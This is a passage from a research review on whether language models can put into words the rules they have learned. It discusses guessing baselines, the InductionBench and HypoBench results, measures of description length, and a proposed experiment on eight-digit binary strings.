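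Another commenter objected that the models were quite small and had no training in reasoning, and that reasoning models might do much better. The researchers agreed that testing more models would help, but replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and was only half a year old. The commenter accepted the correction and found the results more surprising because of it.

Other research has found that models can report some things they learned in training. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, report that models can learn things about themselves that were only implicit in their training data. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* also mentions research in which models trained to estimate house prices could state how much weight they gave each factor.

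A commenter offered one way to reconcile these results. A model trained to choose riskier lotteries may learn this as a trait of the character it plays, because "risk-seeking" describes a familiar type of person. No familiar type of person turns Greek letters into numbers and subtracts them, so the model may learn that rule as a habit unconnected to how it describes itself. The commenter calls this a rough intuition. If it's right, how well a model can state a rule depends mainly on whether English has a ready description of someone who follows it, rather than on the length of the rule's own description.

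The house-price result is hard to reconcile with description length as a measure, because a full statement of a weighted sum is longer than the lookup rule. But if the model gives its weights one at a time, each answer needs only a number, because the factor is already named in the question.

### When a correct statement is a guess

The researchers also trained models on a version of the lookup task that used addition instead of subtraction. After training, the models stated the rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time, but they had done so at a similar rate before training. Adding is the obvious thing to do with two numbers, so a model could give the right answer without any information about its own behaviour.

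Increasing order is probably the most obvious way to sort a list, so the researchers suspect that the models' correct statements about sorting were mostly guesses. When the models had to justify a particular answer, they could see the sorted list they had just written, and anyone shown that list could explain it without having sorted it.

The success rate before training gives a baseline. Suppose a model states the rule correctly with probability *g* before training and *s* afterwards. If it now reports the rule in a share *r* of cases and guesses at the old rate in the rest, then

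*s* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*, so *r* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

If *g* is 40% and *s* is 45%, *r* is only about 8%, so most of the raw score comes from guessing. The correction assumes that training doesn't change how the model guesses. This assumption may be wrong if training makes the model worse at answering questions in general.

Guessing is a particular problem for studying description length in bits, because models write texts with long code lengths less often. A model that knew nothing about its own behaviour would therefore guess rules correctly less often as their code length increased. An experimenter could mistake this for evidence that rules are harder to report when they are harder to put into words, even though the model was only guessing.

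One remedy is to use rules that go against expectations, as subtraction does here. Another is to train two copies of a model on opposite rules, such as increasing and decreasing order, and give credit only if each states its own rule. Zheng and colleagues ran some of their tasks with made-up names, so that a model couldn't choose a weapon based on what it knew about fantasy stories. This had little effect on performance, which suggests that such associations weren't important in those tasks.

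Blind guessing is less of a problem in ArticulateRules, because the model usually has to name a particular word. But the examples are still in the prompt when the model is asked to state the rule, so it can work out the rule again from them. Sherburn and colleagues make a related point, that a correct statement may just be the most likely continuation of the text and not an account of what the model did. An experimenter could check this by giving the same examples to a second model that has never labelled any strings. If the second model states the rule just as often, the first model's statements are no evidence that it can report its own processing.

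### Learning route, model size and reasoning

GPT-4's results, 72% in one experiment and 44% in the other, were for rules it had learned from examples in the prompt. The poor results on table lookup and the grid game were for rules learned through training. The experiments also used different models and different rules, so they don't show whether the way a model learns a rule affects how well it can state it. The trained GPT-3 involved both kinds of learning. Each of its problems used new words and included its own examples, so the training couldn't have stored the answer in its weights. It learned to label strings from a list of examples, but it still couldn't state the rule with the list in view. A clean comparison would teach one model the same rule in both ways, then ask it to state the rule with no examples in the prompt.

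Larger models seem to state rules better, but the evidence that size alone explains this is weak. Sherburn and colleagues found only a small improvement from Ada to GPT-3 and a jump to GPT-4, which had also been trained to follow instructions. They argue that such training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 still did badly after further training of its own. But GPT-3's further training was narrow and taught it much less about answering questions than GPT-4's did. In Hero's Journey, the strongest models came close to people at acting on some of the rules about items, but not at stating them. Larger models might close some of that gap, since two of the six tested, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, are smaller versions of their developers' models.

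Letting models reason first has helped little. When Sherburn and colleagues added five worked examples of reasoning to the prompts for stating a rule, GPT-3's success on "contains the word *W*" stayed at 5%. GPT-4 labelled shapes less accurately when it had to explain the rule first. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and Luo (2025) also argue that written reasoning can make models worse at finding rules. None of these results isolates how reasoning affects a model's ability to state a rule it has already learned. An experiment to test this would have to keep the learned rule fixed and vary only how much the model can reason before stating it.

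How well a model states a rule can also depend on its willingness to commit to an answer. In *Can LLMs play the game of science*, Louapre (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on a card game in which players deduce a hidden rule, and placed them on a scale from overcautious to reckless. A cautious model might have found the right rule but decline to state it. When gpt-oss-20b replies that it doesn't know the rules of a game it plays well, the reply alone doesn't show whether it is being cautious or doesn't know them.

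Training models to explain themselves might help, but it's hard to reward correct explanations when nobody knows exactly what the model is doing. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* proposes training a chess model to give explanations that a second model checks against the board, then testing whether the chess model also gets better at reporting its processing on unrelated tasks. The researchers acknowledge that this could just teach the model to produce what people think an explanation looks like.

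Commenters suggested giving the trained model's explanation to an untrained copy of the model as instructions, and rewarding the trained model if the copy then gets the right answers. The definition of effective description length uses the same arrangement, with the trained model as the writer and the copy as the reader. The instructions would have to be the same for every problem, because otherwise the trained model could cheat by writing down each answer. The researchers liked the idea but expected it to be hard to get working if the model can't explain anything at first, because there would be no good explanations to reward.

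## Which measure best predicts whether a model will state its rule

No published study appears to have compared several of these measures on the same rules to see which best predicts whether a model can state the rule. The strongest correlations available are for other abilities, namely continuing a sequence (Hernández-Orallo's −0.79) and labelling (Wang and colleagues). Two benchmarks are more relevant because they vary the length or structure of a hidden rule and require the model to state it.

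### Two benchmarks that ask for the rule

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong et al., 2025) tested models on transformations of strings over an alphabet of two to four letters. A transformation consists of one to three replacements, such as "*a* becomes *b* after *b*", and leaves every other letter unchanged. The "window" is the number of letters that determine a replacement, including the letter being replaced, so this example has a window of two. Every transformation has a unique smallest set of replacements, and the size of that set is the transformation's minimum description length in this notation.

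The model read a list of strings paired with their transformed versions, with twice as many pairs as it needed in theory to identify the transformation. It then wrote the replacements in a formal notation, and succeeded if they reproduced every transformed string on the list. The table shows the success rate of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025 and the strongest of the six models tested. Each percentage is an average over 270 transformations.

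| What varied | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window (2, 3 or 4 letters) | 95% | 78% | 42% |
| Number of replacements (1, 2 or 3) | 83% | 70% | 63% |
| Alphabet (2, 3 or 4 letters) | 73% | 72% | 70% |

The width of the window had the largest effect on success, and the size of the alphabet had little effect. The number of replacements made a large difference only when the window was wide. Going from one replacement to three lowered o3-mini's success rate from 97% to 93% with a window of two, but from 57% to 28% with a window of four.

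These results also allow a comparison between counting symbols and counting bits. A replacement can apply to any of 4² = 16 combinations of letters with four letters and a window of two, and to any of 2⁴ = 16 with two letters and a window of four. Picking out a combination takes four bits in both cases, and the minimum number of example strings is similar, at 20 and 30 respectively. Yet when the replacements depended only on the original string, o3-mini succeeded on 97% of the transformations with the short window and 37% of those with the long one. Counting symbols predicts lower success with the long window, because its replacements name up to four letters instead of two, while counting bits predicts no difference if all letters are treated as equally likely. However, a wider window probably also makes a transformation harder to find, whatever the length of its description.

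*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that people would normally express in English, such as "students with an A in Math will be admitted". In its synthetic tasks, a program computes the labels from a set of features, and the model sees only a text that mentions those features. The score for the model's hypotheses is the share of true features it found, multiplied by how accurately it described their effects. A model scores 50% if it finds half the features and describes their effects perfectly. Additional wrong hypotheses don't lower the score.

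The best of the four models on the simplest rules was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters. Its score fell by about the same amount when the researchers made the task harder in three quite different ways:

| Task | Score | Is the rule longer? |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, no complications | 93.8% | |
| Deepest combinations of conditions | 38.8% | yes |
| Random errors in the labels | 40.0% | no |
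| Irrelevant features in the text | 38.3% | no |

Label errors and irrelevant features don't change the rule or its description, so they must have made the rule harder to find. Scores may have fallen for deep combinations for the same reason. Longer rules also weren't always harder. When the rule had two conditions instead of one, Llama's score rose from 87.5% to 100% and Qwen's from 81.3% to 93.8%.

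Liu and colleagues also tested how often the models could state the rules without seeing any examples. The models recovered less than 20% of the rules about voting and personality, but more than half of the simplest rules about college admissions and shoe sales. The researchers then inverted the admissions rules so that students with an F in Math got in, keeping the number of words the same. Three of the four models still found the simplest inverted rules, but all four averaged below 15% on the more complex ones. Prior expectations can therefore affect whether a model states a rule, even when the rule's length doesn't change.

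### What favours each predictor

Word count measures what the writer has to produce, and a rule counts as short if the model knows a name for it, such as "prime". But "circle or blue" and "circle xor blue" both have three words, and GPT-4 stated only the first correctly. Counting feature mentions does better when the rules are written with only "and", "or" and "not", since "circle or blue" then has two mentions and "circle xor blue" has four. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* prints GPT-4's statements for five rules that join two features with "and" or "or", and for three that use "xor". On average, the statements fitted 90% of the labels in the first group and 66% in the second.

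GPT-4's way of writing may explain this. Its statements for these rules mostly used only "and", "or" and "not", so an and/or/not formula is close to what it would have had to write. A Bayesian learner whose language included "if and only if" found an exact equivalent for all three "xor" rules. The best predictor may then be the length of a formula written with the operators a particular model tends to use in its explanations. A newer model that readily writes "exactly one of" might find the "xor" rules easy to state. It's also possible that GPT-4 had more trouble learning these rules than stating them.

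Code length has the most direct theoretical connection to whether a model states its rule, because a model is less likely to write an improbable sentence. It also distinguishes the ordinary admissions rules from the inverted ones, because "admitted with an F" is a less probable phrase than "admitted with an A". But a more probable phrase is also easier to guess, which makes code length hard to distinguish from guessability. Code length is therefore useful as a measure of verbalizability only if it predicts how much better a model does than guessing.

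Program length could be a good predictor for models that work out patterns in code before explaining them in English. In puzzles with coloured grids, LeGris and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to come from shorter programs, which supports this idea. But the ranking of one-line rules may depend on the programming language. The reachable fraction can't rank individual rules, but it could help predict what share of a dataset a model will fail to state, if the experimenter already knows the length at which statements start to fail.

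The number of examples needed to single out a rule is an alternative to all of these measures. *InductionBench* offers mixed evidence for it. A wider window requires more examples and lowers success, as this measure would predict. But with a window of four, increasing the alphabet from two letters to four raises the minimum number of examples from 30 strings to 340, and o3-mini's success stayed at 37% for the transformations that depended only on the original string. Its average success across all three classes of transformation in the benchmark fell from 43% to 36%.

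*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) describes a setup in which an experimenter can control how many labeled examples a model needs to find a rule. A company files a message in folder A if the message meets two requirements, each of which is that some property is present or absent. The model knows that the rule is one of 60. Choosing among 60 rules takes 5.9 bits, so the model needs at least six labeled examples. A broad note in words leaves 20 possible rules, and a specific note leaves two, after which one well-chosen example is enough. With notes like these, an experimenter could make two rules about equally easy to find without changing the length of their full descriptions.

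The choice of examples also matters. In the text adventure by Zheng and colleagues, if the guardian's class and role always change together, it may be unclear which of the two determines the weapon's size, no matter how many accounts the model sees. The researchers therefore included pairs of accounts that differ only in class or only in role.

### How a comparison could mislead

If the tested model assigns the code lengths after reading the labelled examples, they could correlate strongly with whether it states the rule, because the code length of the correct statement is then just another way of expressing how likely the model is to write it.

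If the tested model writes the candidate descriptions, the rules it can't state will seem to have long descriptions because it failed to find the short ones. If it also acts as the reader, a description may pass the test even though its wording is too idiosyncratic for anyone else to use. A different model should therefore compute the code lengths. People or other models should write and test the descriptions, working from the true rule, before the experimenter sees any results from the tested model.

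Rules of similar length cause the opposite problem, because they can hide a real relationship. If a measure has a correlation of *r* with success over a wide range of rules, and a narrower set has only a fraction *u* of the spread in length, the expected correlation in the narrower set is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

assuming that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. With *r* = −0.7 and *u* = 1/3, *r*′ is −0.31. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting the relationship would need about 14 rules from the wide range, but about 79 from the narrow one.

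The templates in ArticulateRules have between 3 and 13 words, and most rules in the other experiments are also short, so the experiments cover a narrow range of lengths. Range also affects comparisons between factors. Window size mattered more than the number of replacements in *InductionBench*, but nobody tested more than five replacements, and ten might have had a larger effect than any window size. Success rates also have to vary for a measure to predict them. The trained GPT-3 never stated the rule for seven of the ten templates it had learned in ArticulateRules, so there are no differences in success among those seven for a measure to explain.

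The most serious problem is that longer rules may also take more examples to learn, as the bound from Yang and colleagues suggests. A model may then state more of the longer rules wrongly because it hasn't learned them, even if it can describe everything it learns. Both benchmarks have this problem because neither checks whether a model that states the wrong rule can still label new inputs correctly.

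Adding more examples of the longer rules to the prompt can make the model do worse. Hua and colleagues found that success fell close to zero when they gave models four or five times the minimum number of distinct examples. Repeating the minimum set to reach the same length did much less harm, so prompt length wasn't the main reason. Teaching the rule through training avoids this problem.

### A test on strings of eight digits

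Nobody appears to have tried the design proposed here. It uses rules on which the measures disagree as much as possible. The inputs are the 256 eight-character strings of zeros and ones, which are simple enough that every length can be calculated. For each measure, the table ranks eight rules from easiest to hardest to state, with lengths in brackets and equal ranks for ties. The Python expressions treat the string as a list called `s`.

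| Rule | Words | And/or/not mentions | Python characters | Likely guess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| palindrome | 1 (1) | 6 (16) | 5 (10) | yes |
| mostly ones | 2 (2) | 7 (20 to 48) | 3 (8) | yes |
| starts with 1 | 3 (3) | 1 (1) | 1 (4) | yes |
| sixth is 1 | 3 (3) | 1 (1) | 1 (4) | no |
| odd number of ones | 5 (4) | 8 (64) | 3 (8) | yes |
| third and sixth match | 5 (4) | 4 (4) | 5 (10) | no |
| second, fifth or seventh is 1 | 7 (6) | 3 (3) | 7 (14) | no |
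| first and any of fourth, sixth, eighth are 1, or fourth and sixth are | 8 (14) | 5 (6) | 8 (27) | no |

The word counts and Python lengths are for the shortest versions found, so shorter ones may exist. The last column is only an expectation, which the experiment would replace with measured guess rates. Code lengths are missing because they have to come from a language model that isn't under test.

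Word count and formula length give almost unrelated rankings here (rank correlation −0.11). If models state "odd number of ones" about as often as "third and sixth match", word count is the better predictor for these two rules. If they state the odd-number rule much less often, formula length is the better predictor. "Starts with 1" and "sixth is 1" have equal lengths on all three measures. If models still state one more often than the other after correcting for guesses, that would mean familiarity helps a model report a rule, not just guess it.

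The experiment has five steps:

1. Train a separate copy of the model on each rule, using half of the strings, until it labels at least 98% of the others correctly. Use equal numbers of true and false examples, and record how many examples the copy needs.
2. Ask each trained copy to state its rule many times, with no examples in the prompt. Ask an untrained copy the same question.
3. Give every statement to a separate reader, who labels strings that the trained copy did not see during training. A statement succeeds if the reader's labels agree with the trained copy's own labels on at least 95% of them, again with equal numbers of each label.
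4. Correct for guessing with the earlier formula, *r* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), taking *g* from the untrained copy's statements.
5. Test how well each measure predicts *r* for kinds of rule that played no part in fitting the prediction.

The 98% requirement makes it unlikely that a wrong statement comes from failing to learn the rule. It may also exclude some rules, which would narrow the range again, so the experimenter should report how many rules fail to reach it and how long they are. The number of examples recorded in the first step can also serve as a predictor, and if it predicts *r* as well as any description length does, length adds nothing to the prediction. Because long training can damage a model's ability to answer questions, the experimenter should also ask each trained copy to explain an unrelated rule that the untrained model can explain. If a copy can't do this, its failure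 to state the trained rule isn't evidence about that rule.

Comparing the reader's labels with the trained copy's own labels, rather than the true rule's, gives credit for an accurate statement of a slightly wrong rule. It also accepts unusual wording. In *InductionBench*, models sometimes gave several special-case replacements, such as "after *aab*", "after *bab*" and "after *cab*", where one general replacement, "after *ab*", would do. A strict comparison with the shortest set of replacements marks all of these wrong, though a reader could use them to label many strings correctly.

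The score can depend on which model reads the statement. Liu and colleagues had models label real texts using their own and each other's hypotheses. GPT-4o-mini's hypotheses gave 75% accuracy when GPT-4o-mini applied them, but 65% when Llama did. At least two models from different developers should therefore score each statement.

A reader can also fail to apply a rule even when it is stated perfectly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-70B had to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt instructed the model to assume that they were and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped with short and moderate sequences, but accuracy collapsed on long ones. Before scoring any statements, the experimenter should give each reader the true description and keep only the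 rules that the reader can apply. Eight digits should be short enough for most current models.

The same readers must judge the untrained copy's guesses against the same pass mark, because a statement can fit a rule by luck. In the message-sorting task, *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* separates notes that are about the actual rule from notes that agree with it by chance. If all 60 rules are equally likely, a note that fits 20 of them has a one in three chance of agreeing with an unrelated rule, while a note that fits two has a one in thirty chance. Vague statements are therefore more likely to pass by luck, and a strict pass mark excludes most of them.

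### Predicting new kinds of rule

Eight rules are enough to show where the measures disagree but too few to choose between them, because even a rank correlation of 0.7 could easily be due to chance. Each rule in the table can represent a family. For example, "sixth is 1" belongs with the other rules about one digit, and "odd number of ones" belongs with rules about an odd number of ones among the first five digits or the last six.

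To test each measure, the experimenter should leave out a whole family of rules, fit the relationship between length and success on the other families, and predict the success rate for the family left out. Repeating this for every family gives each measure an average error. Rules from one family need to stay together because they are so similar. If "third is 1" is used to fit a prediction and "sixth is 1" to test it, the prediction can succeed just because of that similarity.

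The numbers in the next table are invented to show the calculation. The predictions for each family come from fits to other families.

| Family left out | Untrained copy, *g* | Trained copy, *s* | Corrected rate, *r* | Predicted from words | Predicted from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starts with 1 | 30% | 93% | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| palindrome | 20% | 84% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| odd number of ones | 25% | 40% | 20% | 70% | 25% |
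| second, fifth or seventh is 1 | 0% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 70% |

For "starts with 1", the corrected rate is (0.93 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.90. The prediction from word count is off by 10 percentage points and the one from formula length by 5. Over the four families, the average error is 20 points for word count and 10 for formula length. Ignoring length and predicting the average of the other three families would give an error of 30 points, so both measures improve prediction in this example, and formula length is better.

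That result depends almost entirely on one family. Without "odd number of ones", the average error is 10 points for word count and about 12 for formula length, so word count becomes the better predictor. A reliable comparison would need dozens of families, including many with long descriptions. The experimenter could then repeatedly resample the families at random, recalculate the errors, and count how often the same measure has the smaller error.
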